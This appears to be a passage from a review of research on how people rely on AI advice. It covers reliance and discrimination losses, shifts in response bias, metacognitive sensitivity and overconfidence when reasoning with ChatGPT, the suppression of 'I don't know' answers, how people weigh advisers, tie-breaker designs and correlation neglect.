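Suppose 50 of the 100 disagreements involve clear images and 50 involve blurry ones. The AI is right about 40 of the clear images and 20 of the blurry ones. The rational decision-maker accepts its advice on every clear image, rejects it on every blurry one, and gets 40 + 30 = 70 right. Always accepting, the best fixed policy, yields 60 correct answers. Choosing case by case can therefore add at most ten.

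Reviewer A's results fit someone who accepted the advice on 48 clear images and 24 blurry ones. A got 64 right, six fewer than the rational decision-maker's 70. Guo and colleagues divide such a shortfall into two parts by calculating the best score for someone who accepts advice as often as A does. The best way to use 72 acceptances is to accept the advice on all 50 clear images and 22 blurry ones, which gives 65.6 correct answers on average. The 4.4 difference between 70 and 65.6 is the reliance loss, which comes from accepting too often or too seldom. The remaining 1.6 is the discrimination loss, which comes from accepting advice on the wrong cases.

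Reviewer B's results fit someone who accepted advice on 28 clear images and 4 blurry ones. B fell 14 answers short, of which 10.8 was reliance loss and 3.2 was discrimination loss. To compare different experiments, Guo and colleagues divide each loss by what choosing case by case can add, which here is ten answers. This gives a reliance loss of 0.44 and a discrimination loss of 0.16 for A, and 1.08 and 0.32 for B.

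A and B each departed from the rational choice 26 times, but A lost fewer correct answers on average because most of A's mistakes were on images where accepting and rejecting the advice were close to equally good. On a blurry image, the AI has a 40% chance of being right and the reviewer 60%, so accepting the advice lowers the expected number of correct answers by 0.2. On a clear image, the AI has an 80% chance of being right, and rejecting its advice lowers the expected number by 0.6. A accepted advice on 24 blurry images and rejected it on 2 clear ones, whereas B accepted it on 4 blurry images and rejected it on 22 clear ones.

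The two methods also lead to different conclusions about how much advice reviewer A should accept. The rational decision-maker accepts half of the AI's recommendations, so by that standard A accepts far too many. The signal detection calculation suggested that A should accept slightly more. The results differ because the calculation took A's ability to judge advice as fixed, while the rational decision-maker makes full use of the difference between clear and blurry images. If A became more reluctant to accept advice in general, with a c of zero and the same d′, the score would fall from 64 to about 62. Accepting less advice would help A only if the extra rejections were mainly on blurry images. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that, in practice, attempts to reduce one loss will probably affect the other.

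Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from the American law-school admission test with an AI's help. Explanations did not improve the results, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did accept more advice than they should have, but lost very little by doing so. Most of the loss came from accepting advice on the wrong questions. An explanation that lowered people's general trust in the AI would therefore have helped them little.

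In an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues on predicting rearrests, people who answered before seeing the AI's prediction had a lower reliance loss than people who saw it straight away, but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first seems to have brought the amount of advice they took closer to the right level without helping them choose which advice to take.

The third experiment, by Lai and Tan, used the fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even a rational decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from seeing their answers. Almost any display would therefore have failed to produce complementarity, and comparing final accuracy across displays would not have shown why.

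These estimates depend on how likely the AI was to be right in each case, which is hard to know when every case is a different piece of text. For their main results, Guo and colleagues treated the rational decision-maker as if it knew how each case would turn out, which sets the standard too high. They reached the same conclusions with a more cautious method that groups similar cases. The framework also does not explain why people are bad at telling when to follow the AI. They may misjudge the AI's chance of being right, or their own.

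### A change in how much evidence people require

An AI's recommendations can also change how people approach the task itself. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) showed 290 people in Britain sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present in each set. They randomly assigned participants to five groups. One worked without AI. Three received recommendations that were right 70% of the time. Of these three, one received only the recommendations, another also received an explanation and signs of uncertainty, and the third also had tools for exploring other interpretations. The fifth group had "hypothesis-driven" support, which let them explore the evidence and its uncertainty but recommended no answer. Everyone did ten training trials with feedback, then ten test trials without feedback.

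The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or in d′, which here measures how well people told real themes from false ones. They did differ in c, which here measures how much evidence people wanted before answering that a theme was present, not how readily they accepted advice. People working without AI wanted a lot of evidence, with a c of 1.16. Recommendations lowered c by 0.19 on their own, by 0.34 with an explanation and by 0.21 with the exploration tools. Hypothesis-driven support lowered it by 0.09, which was not a significant difference.

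A lower criterion means fewer missed themes and more false ones. Benk and Miller call this a hidden bias because it doesn't show up in accuracy or agreement with the AI, and they warn that a forensic analyst with this bias might accuse more innocent people. Whether the change is harmful depends on the task. Participants who worked alone were so cautious that the lower criterion among those given recommendations was closer to neutral, and in cancer screening a lower criterion might be welcome.

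Participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity (d′) but did not differ in response bias (c), and Benk and Miller conclude that expertise gives no protection. That result alone does not show that recommendations shifted knowledgeable people as much as everyone else. The participants were also not professionals.

The experiment is also weaker evidence for choosing between recommendations alone and hypothesis-driven support than its headline suggests. Ten test trials per person give very rough estimates of c. The estimates for the two kinds of support differ by only 0.10, and each has a standard error of 0.06, so the difference could be due to chance. The difference in effort was larger, with people taking an average of 48.5 seconds per decision with hypothesis-driven support and 28.9 seconds with only a recommendation.

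## How well people judge their own answers, with and without AI

People working alone are usually more confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones, but often only slightly. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025) gave 207 people in the United States 20 logical reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT) to answer without AI. Participants rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100, averaging 78 for correct answers and 73 for wrong ones. The average type 2 AUC was 0.61.

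For someone with that AUC, confidence is a limited guide to which answers are right. Suppose they answer 10 of the 20 questions correctly and then sort their answers by how sure they were. If their ratings follow bell curves, about six of the ten surest answers will be right, and about four of the other ten. The group that took Maier and colleagues' fractions test without AI had an average AUC of 0.75, which would make the split roughly seven and three.

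### Typical scores by task

In the largest dataset Rahnev analysed, 70 people each gave 3,000 answers on a simple visual task. Their average meta-d′ was 1.14, which corresponds to a type 2 AUC of about 0.68. In *Measurement of metacognition of emotional dimensions*, 29 people judged valence (how pleasant or unpleasant something is) and arousal (how stirring or calming it is) in two sessions.

| Task, without AI | People | Average type 2 AUC |
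|---|---|---|
| Simple visual judgments | 70 | about 0.68 |
| Emotional valence | 29 | 0.65 and 0.67 |
| LSAT reasoning | 207 | 0.61 |
| Emotional arousal | 29 | 0.54 and 0.57 |

AUC also depends on skill, so these figures do not show that people judge their own answers better on one task than another. Mazancieux, Fleming and colleagues (2020), in *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?*, gave 181 young adults in France four tasks with 40 questions each. Participants had to say which of two circles held more dots, remember which words had appeared together, answer general knowledge questions, and add up the numbers in a string such as 7A5N2 while remembering the letters. Their average skill, measured as d′, ranged from 0.92 on the dots to 2.58 on the string puzzle. At those skill levels, a person who made perfect use of their evidence would have an AUC of about 0.65 on the dots and 0.86 on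 the puzzle.

The M-ratio removes much of this effect. In the same experiment, it was highest, and about equal, for word pairs and general knowledge, lower for the puzzle, and lowest for the dots. *Metacognitive Domains Are Not Aligned along a Dimension of Internal-External Information Source* found a similar order in a much smaller sample of 19 people, with an average M-ratio of 1.38 for memory, 0.84 for vision and about 0.65 for two tasks involving movement.

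A ratio of 1.38 is above 1, which is supposed to be the best anyone can do with their evidence. Mazancieux and colleagues suggest that this could happen when people who expect not to remember a word don't search their memory very hard. They are then more likely to get the answer wrong, and they know they barely tried. Memory and knowledge questions also vary a lot in difficulty, which inflates the M-ratio.

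Published AUCs for professional diagnosis are scarce. *AI calls the bluff* gives confidence ratings for one radiologist, who was right about 65% of the time when distinguishing benign breast lesions from an aggressive form of cancer. When the radiologist called a lesion cancer, confidence averaged 3.59 for correct calls and 2.92 for wrong ones. When the radiologist called a lesion benign, confidence averaged 3.14 for correct calls and 3.27 for missed cancers. These ratings would have helped to identify false alarms but not missed cancers, which are the errors at stake when a doctor calls a lesion benign and an AI disagrees. This is only an illustration, based on one radiologist and about 15 missed cancers, but it shows how a single overall score can hide a weakness in the decisions that matter most.

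### Differences between people

In Fernandes and colleagues' LSAT experiments, between 15% and 20% of people in each group had an AUC of 0.5 or less. The researchers describe these people's confidence as effectively random, or worse. But 20 questions are too few to conclude that about anyone. If every participant had a true AUC of 0.62, chance alone would give their measured scores a standard deviation of about 0.13 and put roughly 18% of them below 0.5. The actual standard deviations were 0.11 and 0.12. The results are therefore consistent with no large differences in self-knowledge between participants.

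Rahnev compared the two halves of people's answers and found that longer tests do pick up real differences. An employer would also want to know whether someone who judges themselves well on one task does so on others. Using a statistical model that pools information across people, Mazancieux and colleagues estimated correlations of 0.28 to 0.69 between M-ratios on different tasks, but these estimates were imprecise. When they calculated each person's M-ratio separately, only two of the six correlations were clearly above zero, at 0.21 and 0.25. These lower figures are probably too low, because the separate scores were very noisy with 40 questions per task.

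In *Domain generality in metacognitive ability*, Lund, Correa and colleagues (2025) estimated that no more than 15% to 20% of the variation in how well people judge their own answers is shared across perception, memory and general knowledge. The link was weakest between two sets of knowledge questions, one on nutrition and one on the world economy, even though the researchers had matched them for difficulty and format. How well a person judges their answers on one subject is therefore a poor guide to how well they will do so on another.

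### Whether expertise helps

More skilled people have better evidence, so their confidence should separate right answers from wrong ones more clearly. A knowledge test in *The Dunning–Kruger effect does not account for Covid-scepticism or vaccine hesitancy* showed this pattern. People with higher scores were more confident when right and less confident when wrong, while low scorers were unsure of nearly everything, including their correct answers.

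*Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* found the opposite on some questions. Clinicians judged claims about vaccine efficacy and p-values, a common measure of statistical evidence. They were overconfident overall, though more confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones. This difference was larger among those who got fewer than four of 12 claims right than among those who did better. The better performers were very confident in their correct answers and almost as confident in their wrong ones.

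The clinicians' result is based on average ratings, which can differ only slightly when someone rates everything near the top of the scale. Even so, it is a reason not to assume that competent professionals will feel unsure about the errors they still make. The questions were also about statistics rather than diagnosis, and the same clinicians might judge themselves better on cases like those they see every week.

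### Reasoning with ChatGPT

In the first of two experiments by Fernandes and colleagues, 246 people answered 20 LSAT questions with ChatGPT, running the 2024 model GPT-4o, in a window next to each question. They had to send it at least one message per question. Afterwards, they estimated that they had got 16.5 questions right on average, but the actual average was 13.0.

This experiment had no group without AI, so the researchers compared its results with an earlier study by Jansen and colleagues, in which 3,543 people took the same test unaided and averaged 9.5. The second experiment, with 452 participants, added a control group and promised a bonus for accurate estimates, in case people in the first had not bothered to keep track.

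| | First experiment, with AI | Second experiment, with AI | Second experiment, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 246 | 245 | 207 |
| Correct answers out of 20 | 13.0 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Their own estimate | 16.5 | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Overestimate | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Confidence when right | 82 | 86 | 78 |
| Confidence when wrong | 77 | 83 | 73 |
| Type 2 AUC | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

In the second experiment, AI raised people's scores by 3.6 questions and their estimates of those scores by 3.5, so they overestimated themselves about as much with AI as without it. Aalto University, the lead researchers' own institution, titled its summary *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, which goes further than this result supports. The first experiment had suggested that AI made people's overestimation about twice as strong, but it compared its participants with people in a different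 study.

Many of the answers people were judging came largely from ChatGPT. In the first experiment, 59% of participants described relying on it heavily, often by pasting in the question and taking the answer. Participants guessed that ChatGPT alone would have got 17.7 questions right, but its average was 13.7. They may therefore have overestimated their own performance mostly because they overestimated the AI's. If so, a better AI would have made the same estimates roughly correct without making anyone more self-aware.

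When a person gets better at a task unaided, their AUC normally rises too. Here accuracy rose from 49% to 67% but the AUC hardly moved, so ChatGPT seems to have given participants more correct answers without making them better at telling which answers were correct. The researchers also did not record what people would have answered before consulting ChatGPT. The AUC describes how well participants judged their final answers overall, and they might have judged them better or worse on questions where they and ChatGPT disagreed.

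On average, participants did slightly worse than ChatGPT alone in both experiments, so there was no complementarity. Fernandes and colleagues see a hint of it in the 55% and 59% of participants who beat ChatGPT's average. But people who copied ChatGPT's answers would also have beaten that average about half the time, because its score varied between runs.

Knowing more about how AI works did not appear to help people judge their own answers. People who said they knew more overestimated their scores slightly more, with a correlation of about 0.2 in both experiments, and had somewhat lower AUCs in the second. These relationships are weak, and participants rated their own knowledge, so some may have overestimated both their knowledge and their scores.

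### The Dunning-Kruger pattern

In 1999 the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that people who did badly on a test tended to overestimate their performance, while the best performers underestimated theirs. Critics argue that this pattern, known as the Dunning-Kruger effect, is partly a statistical artefact, because people who score low through bad luck appear overconfident if they estimate their performance from their usual ability.

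To deal with this, Fernandes and colleagues fitted a model that treats a person's skill as separate from their score on the day:

estimated share correct = Φ((skill + b) ÷ σ)

Here Φ is the inverse of the z used to calculate d′. It converts a position on the standard bell curve into a proportion, so a skill of 0 means getting half the questions right. b is a general tendency to overestimate, and σ represents how little people know about their own skill. A σ above 1 pulls everyone's estimate towards the middle, which makes weak performers overestimate more than strong ones.

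For Jansen and colleagues' participants, who had no AI, b was 0.23 and σ was 1.78. For the first group with AI, b was 0.45 and σ was 1.01. Putting two levels of skill into the formula gives these estimates:

| Expected score out of 20 | Estimate without AI | Estimate with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 6.2 | 8.8 | 9.6 |
| 13.8 | 13.2 | 16.5 |

Without AI, the weaker person overestimates by 2.6 questions and the stronger one underestimates by 0.6. With AI, both overestimate by about three. This is what Fernandes and colleagues mean when they report that the Dunning-Kruger effect disappeared. In the second experiment, σ was 1.53 without AI and 1.13 with it, which is consistent with this, though the plausible ranges for the two figures overlap.

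The effect disappeared because high scorers had become overconfident too, not because low scorers had become more realistic. Low scorers still overestimated the most in the raw results. In the first experiment, the 110 people in the bottom group overestimated their scores by an average of 4.5 questions, compared with 1.7 for the 22 people in the top group.

The AI had also narrowed the range of scores. Everyone above the bottom group scored 14, 15 or 16, so there was little difference in performance to notice. Fernandes and colleagues accept that AI may have left people equally skilled and equally unaware. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) also interprets the results as a separation between performance and self-assessment, and argues that AI does not produce a steeper Dunning-Kruger curve.

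Researchers disagree about what the pattern means even without AI. Kruger and Dunning argued that people who lack a skill also lack the means to notice their mistakes, which they called a dual burden. *Skill and self-knowledge* tested this explanation with confidence ratings for individual answers and argued against it. The low scorers on the knowledge test described earlier had poor metacognitive sensitivity but were not overconfident.

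### Saying "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 people, on how AI affects whether people decline to answer when they are unsure. Participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always leave a question blank or say they did not know.

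The researchers chose these questions because the AI, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. The AI sometimes failed to respond, so the second experiment used answers it had given earlier. In that experiment, the rates were 44% without AI and 3% with access to it.

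The other three experiments also tested the effect of money. Some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically instead of on request.

| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
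| Third (812 people) | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth (843 people) | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth (853 people) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Only the third experiment measured confidence. With no money at stake, people without AI rated their confidence at 30 out of 100 on average and were right 28% of the time, so as a group they were almost perfectly calibrated. People with AI averaged 76 and were right 10% of the time. In Shaw and Nave's "cognitive surrender" experiments, which Marcoccia and colleagues discuss, people who consulted a mistaken AI likewise became less accurate and more confident.

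The fall in "I don't know" answers shows that people became more willing to answer. If each person answers only when their confidence is above a threshold, they will answer more often when the threshold drops or their confidence rises. Marcoccia and colleagues favour a lower threshold as the explanation, but the jump in confidence suggests that people may have kept much the same threshold and felt that the AI's answer met it.

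Neither change by itself means that metacognitive sensitivity fell, since a participant whose confidence rose equally on every question would decline to answer fewer questions but still rank their answers in the same order of confidence. The experiments show that calibration became much worse, but they leave open whether sensitivity changed, because Marcoccia and colleagues report average confidence without separating right answers from wrong ones.

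Besides encouraging guessing, the AI must have led some people to abandon correct answers, or not to work out answers they could have reached alone. If people had only replaced "I don't know" with the AI's wrong answers, the number of correct answers would have stayed the same. Instead, it fell by more than half when no money was at stake.

Money made people consult the AI less often, on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4 in the third experiment and on 4.5 instead of 5.3 in the fourth. Those with AI got more answers right in all three experiments. The researchers had predicted that money would make people decline more often, but less so when AI was available. Money did make people decline slightly more often, but the effect was similar with and without AI. People with AI still declined far less often than people without it.

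Under these payments, people should have declined any question they had less than a 50% chance of getting right. By that standard, even people without AI answered too often. In the third experiment, they declined only 21% of the questions and got about 42% of the rest right. That works out to a loss of about 8 cents over the six questions, compared with about 38 cents for people with AI.

The choice of questions limits what the experiments can show about ordinary use. Newer models, including GPT-5.5, often got five of the six questions right. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that relying on the advice cannot have been sensible delegation because it was usually wrong, but participants who had found AI reliable elsewhere had some reason to expect a good answer here too. If the AI were usually right, accepting its answer would often be better than saying "I don't know", and the researchers acknowledge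 that they have not tested how people behave in this case. The results are good evidence that a plausible answer can silence people's doubts, but they don't show how often this does harm.

People without AI declined to answer only 17% of questions in the third experiment, about half the rate in the other experiments. Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that having to rate their confidence encouraged these participants to guess, and they dropped the ratings afterwards.

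### Overestimating oneself and ignoring the AI

People who overestimate their own ability can also rely too little on AI. In *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023), 249 people answered logical reasoning questions and then saw an AI's advice. Those who overestimated their performance relied on the AI less than the others did, and so missed out on correct advice.

Some participants received a tutorial that showed them the right answers and explained why their own were wrong. The tutorial made their self-assessments more accurate. Those who had overestimated themselves then used the AI's advice better, but those who had underestimated themselves used it worse and got fewer questions right. Across all participants, the improvements in how well they used the advice and how many questions they got right were too small to distinguish from chance.

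He et al. suggest that the tutorial left the underestimators feeling superior to the AI. Underestimating oneself can be useful when the AI is better at the task, because it makes a person more willing to accept advice that is usually right. Correcting the underestimate without also telling people how good the AI is can shift their reliance bias toward too little reliance on the AI.

This experiment came before most people had much experience with chatbots, and people may under-rely on AI less now. Its results do not conflict with those of Fernandes and colleagues. Participants in the earlier study judged their own unaided skill and could compare the AI's advice with it, while those in the later study had to use ChatGPT and then judged the answers they had produced with it. Both studies compared estimated scores with actual scores, which measures calibration, not sensitivity.

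### Explanations and overconfidence

Explanations of the AI's advice did not improve self-assessment in He and colleagues' experiment. *Knowing (Not) to Know*, in *Information Systems Research*, reports a case where a different kind of explanation did. The researchers recruited 149 German estate agents to predict the asking prices of flats, and 200 finance and insurance professionals to predict whether borrowers would repay loans. For each case, participants could make the prediction themselves or hand it over to an AI. They did not see the AI's predictions until the end, and they got no feedback on their performance along the way.

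Before starting, a randomly chosen group saw charts of how each piece of information generally affected the AI's predictions, along with three examples. These participants judged their own ability more accurately than the others, handed more cases to the AI, and were better at choosing which ones to hand over. The effect appeared mainly among people who discovered that the AI's reasoning differed from their own and then became less overconfident. The researchers found no change in how participants approached the task or how well they understood the AI.

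A general fall in overconfidence improves calibration, but a person needs sensitivity to choose the right cases to hand over to the AI. The researchers give an example of how an explanation could improve both. A loan officer learns that the AI gives a lot of weight to whether an applicant is a new client, which she had thought unimportant, so she starts to doubt her judgments about new clients in particular. If those judgments are worse than her others, her confidence now separates her good predictions from her bad ones more clearly. If they are not, she will hand over cases she should have kept.

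Participants never saw the AI's prediction before deciding, so the explanations could not help them spot the AI's mistakes or persuade them to accept a particular wrong answer. People who see both a recommendation and an explanation face a different choice, so the benefit may not carry over to decisions to accept or override advice.

People's sensitivity to their own errors is above chance in almost every task researchers have tested, but well short of perfect. AI's effect on their level of confidence depends much more on the task, because people seem to be about equally sure whether or not the AI warrants that confidence. In Fernandes and colleagues' first experiment, participants with AI had an average confidence of about 81 and were right 65% of the time. On Marcoccia and colleagues' film questions, with different people and a different AI, average confidence was 76 and only 10% of answers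 were right.

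## How people weigh AI advice against their own confidence

Someone who doubts their own answer still has to decide how much weight to give the AI's. The right weight depends on how accurate each usually is, how confident each is this time, and how informative that confidence is. A confident answer means little from an adviser who is always confident. Zonca and colleagues ran two experiments, with 89 participants in total, to measure how close people come to the right weight.

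### Seven artificial advisers

Participants watched a cloud of moving dots for half a second, marked the direction of movement and rated their confidence. They then saw an artificial adviser's answer and confidence rating for the same dots, gave a final answer, and found out the true direction. They earned more money for accurate answers and for confidence ratings that tracked their accuracy. Each participant completed 54 trials with each of seven advisers.

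The researchers built the advisers from each participant's own results. One adviser matched the participant's accuracy, average confidence and sensitivity, and the other six each differed in one trait. One was 20 percentage points more accurate than the participant, and another was 20 points less accurate. Two more differed by the same amounts in confidence. The last two differed in sensitivity, so one adviser's confidence closely tracked its accuracy and the other's was unrelated to it.

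Participants answered by marking directions on a circle, so the researchers could measure how far they moved towards the advice. If a participant marked 40°, the adviser marked 80° and the participant then settled on 54°, they had moved 14 of the 40 degrees towards the advice, giving it a weight of 0.35. If the adviser is as accurate as the participant, the weight should average about 0.5.

Zonca and colleagues used a Bayesian model to find the best answer for each trial. The model calculated the most probable direction of the dots from the two answers, the two confidence ratings, and its current estimates of each party's accuracy, average confidence and sensitivity. It then used the feedback to update those estimates for the next trial. Because the model had only the information that the participant had at that point, it is a fairer standard than the one in Guo and colleagues' main analysis,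 which compared people with a decision-maker who knew how each case would turn out.

Advice raised participants' accuracy from 42% to 51% in the first experiment and from 43% to 53% in the second. The table shows how many percentage points their final accuracy fell below the model's.

| Adviser | Shortfall, first experiment | Shortfall, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate than the participant | 12 | 10 |
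| Confidence closely tracked accuracy | 8 | 6 |
| Same as the participant | 4 | 4 |
| Less confident | 4 | None clear |
| More confident | 3 (not significant) | None clear |
| Less accurate | 1 (not significant) | None clear |
| Confidence unrelated to accuracy | 0 | None clear |

With the more accurate adviser, participants in the first experiment improved by 16 points but still finished 6 points below the adviser, so they would have done better by copying it every time. The Bayesian model finished about 6 points above the adviser because the participants' own answers also contained useful information.

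People therefore lost the most with the best advisers. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) reports a similar pattern for 127 people who did a signal detection task with a diagnostic aid. Their performance fell furthest below the best possible level when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. In both situations, people should give their own judgment less weight relative to the aid's, but participants did not increase their reliance on the aid enough.

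Part of this pattern is arithmetic. Someone who gives every adviser the same middling weight loses little when the adviser is about as good as they are, and a lot when it is much better. The growing shortfall shows that people adjust that weight too little, but not that they become more suspicious as the adviser improves.

### Two errors in weighing advice

Zonca and colleagues attribute the shortfalls to two errors, one of which is that people give too much weight to their own judgment. The average weight on advice was 0.36 in the first experiment and 0.35 in the second, although the advisers were on average as accurate as the participants. It stayed below 0.5 even with the adviser who was 20 points more accurate. People also discounted the adviser's confidence. They responded less strongly than the Bayesian model to both confidence ratings, but the gap was about seven times larger for the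 adviser's rating than for their own.

The other error is failing to apply general knowledge about an adviser to the case at hand. Participants in the first experiment noticed that the more accurate adviser outperformed them, though they estimated the difference at about 10 points when it was 20. But according to the researchers' statistical model, they gave an adviser 20 points more accurate than themselves only about 0.06 more weight, when they should have given it about 0.17 more.

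An adviser who was 20 points more confident than the participant, but no more accurate, also gained about 0.06. An adviser could gain as much influence by sounding more confident as by being right more often. Participants corrected for an adviser's habit of giving high ratings, but not nearly enough.

These errors partly offset each other with an overconfident adviser, because its high ratings pushed people towards the weight they should have given it. This may be why people fell only 3 points short with the more confident adviser and 4 points short with the less confident one, although both should have received equal weight.

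### Telling people the facts

People might misuse advice because they don't know how good the adviser is, or how good they are themselves. In the first experiment, participants had to work this out from feedback, and they could not tell the adviser with informative confidence from the one with meaningless confidence. The second experiment removed this difficulty by showing participants, before they met each adviser, both parties' accuracy and average confidence, along with graphs of how well each party's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

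In the second experiment, participants could tell the advisers apart on every trait, but they made the same errors as people in the first. On a scale where 1 means matching the Bayesian model's weight exactly, they scored only 0.01 higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Zonca and colleagues conclude that the main limit is how people process the information, not a lack of it.

The information may have helped a little. The shortfall was 2 points smaller with each of the two best advisers, and participants' overconfidence fell from 23 points to 16. But these comparisons are imprecise because they are between two groups of about 45 people. The researchers explained how to read the graphs but not how to use them, so someone who learned that an adviser was 20 points more accurate may not have realized that its answer deserved roughly two-thirds of the weight. The experiment did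 not test whether people would do better with a recommended weight.

### Self-knowledge and good use of advice

Participants whose confidence better separated their right answers from their wrong ones (higher metacognitive sensitivity) also used advice better. The relationship corresponds to a correlation of about 0.4, and it remained when the researchers controlled for task accuracy and when they used a measure designed to separate self-knowledge from skill. Participants with low metacognitive sensitivity responded too weakly to differences in confidence, both their own and the adviser's, and to differences in accuracy.

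Less sensitive people did worse than was possible with the information they had. The method does not guarantee this result. A person with uninformative confidence has less information to use, but the Bayesian model accounted for that because it used the same ratings.

Calibration mattered at least as much as sensitivity. Overconfidence correlated at about −0.5 with good use of advice, and overconfident people gave advisers less weight. Sensitivity alone therefore doesn't fully explain how people use advice, since a person can know which of their answers are weakest and still be too confident in all of them to change any.

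These results don't prove that better self-knowledge causes better use of advice. Some participants may have paid more attention, which would have improved both their confidence ratings and their final answers. The financial rewards gave everyone a reason to concentrate, but some may still have concentrated more than others.

Skill at using advice, whatever its cause, made a large difference to how much participants gained. The third who used advice worst gained between 0 and 2 points with most advisers and lost 4 points with the least accurate one. The third who used it best gained 13 points on average, and 7 with the least accurate adviser. People who did badly at the task alone also tended to have poorer self-knowledge. Zonca and colleagues call this a "triple burden", because the people who most need advice are also the worst at using it.

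The task was narrow. Young volunteers judged dots and learned the correct answer seconds later, while doctors and lenders often wait months for feedback or never get it. The advisers also gave no reasons, so participants could not judge an answer by its content the way they might with a chatbot.

### Letting a second person settle disagreements

People also favour their own answers in more realistic tasks. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, people who disagreed with the AI accepted only 34% of its correct advice and 20% of its wrong advice (d′ ≈ 0.43, c ≈ +0.63).

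Berger and colleagues' hybrid confirmation tree doesn't ask anyone to judge advice. One person answers without seeing the AI's advice. If the person and the AI agree, that answer stands; otherwise, the case goes to a second person.

To test this, they used answers people had given without AI and tried every possible pairing of a first person with a tie-breaker. The tree was more accurate than individuals advised by AI in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. The gains ranged from 0.2 points for judging the tone of beer reviews to 6.6 for spotting fake hotel reviews. However, the tree takes up a second person's time whenever it needs a tie-breaker, which happened in 20% of cases for expert endoscopists and 49% for the hotel reviews.

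The tree does not filter out the AI's mistakes. It beat advised individuals by about 10 points when the AI was right but did about 12 points worse than they did when the AI was wrong. It did better overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. If those differences held, the advantage would disappear once the AI's accuracy fell to about 53%. In one dataset, ChatGPT 3.5 judged only 52% of news headlines correctly (counting "unsure" as wrong), and the tree's estimated gain of 3 points was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

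Who breaks the tie also matters. Berger and colleagues divided the people in five datasets into low, middle and high performers, according to their accuracy without AI:

| First person | Gain over AI advice with a low-performing tie-breaker | With a middle performer | With a high performer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low performer | −1.0 | +9.3 | +17.0 |
| Middle performer | −3.3 | +3.3 | +9.7 |
| High performer | −2.9 | +2.1 | +5.6 |

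When a low performer had the casting vote, everyone did worse in the tree than with advice. Berger and colleagues suggest giving senior staff the casting vote, since they would see only the disputed cases.

They also compared the tree with 16 versions of AI support that included explanations or other information. The tree was clearly better than 11 of them and worse than three. All three involved the hotel reviews, where an unaided tie-breaker was little better than chance. People who saw the AI's answer with a statement of its accuracy did 6 points better than the tree.

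These results are good evidence that people given AI advice waste useful answers, but weaker evidence for the tree. Nobody in the data worked as a tie-breaker. A real tie-breaker would know that each case was in dispute, and might think harder or guess what the AI had said. The tree also uses more labour than a single advised person, and Berger and colleagues did not test what a second opinion would add to ordinary AI advice.

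Always siding with the AI would have settled disagreements about as well as the tie-breakers did, based on the averages given earlier. The second person may still be worth paying for where people are as good as the AI, or where the law requires a human decision.

Low performers had more reason than high performers to accept advice, but Berger and colleagues found no systematic difference in how strongly the two groups leaned towards accepting it. As in the dots experiment, people did not adjust their reliance to their skill at the task.

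### Counting the same evidence twice

Judging how accurate an adviser is may not be enough to decide how much weight its advice deserves, because its evidence can overlap with one's own. Suppose a radiologist and an AI both detect a dark patch on a scan, which raises the odds of cancer from even to 3 to 1. The radiologist also knows the patient's history, which favors no cancer by 5 to 1. Together, the patch and the history give odds of 3 to 5, or a 38% chance of cancer. The AI has only the scan, so it reports 75%, based on a patch the radiologist has already taken into account.

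That report gives the radiologist no new information, because she has already taken the patch into account. If she treats it as independent evidence, she multiplies her odds by 3 again, gets 9 to 5, or 64%, and wrongly switches to the AI's answer. Economists call this correlation neglect. It can also make people too sure when an adviser agrees with them, because they mistake agreement for independent corroboration (*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, 2026).

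Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, work out when this mistake does harm. In their model, a person who ignores the overlap combines the two opinions like this:

combined log-odds = own log-odds + β × AI's log-odds

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), and β is how much the person trusts the AI, where 1 means taking the AI's evidence at full strength. The radiologist who switched had a β of 1. With a β of 0.25, she would have ended at 44% and kept her own answer, so distrusting the AI can protect someone who double-counts evidence.

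In the model, advice makes such a person less accurate only if the AI is weak and they already have more than 1 − β/2 of its evidence. For someone with full trust (β = 1), that means more than half. Even then, the average harm is small because double-counting changes the decision only in close cases. The formulas give a maximum loss of about 1.5 percentage points when β is 1. Correlation neglect therefore can't explain the much larger losses in experiments where people follow wrong advice, unless those people also trust the AI too much.

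Kong and colleagues then estimated people's trust from an existing dataset, ChatBench. Online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, stated their confidence, and then answered again with help from either GPT-4o or a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8b. In the 2,199 answer pairs that the researchers analysed, accuracy rose from 61% to 82%.

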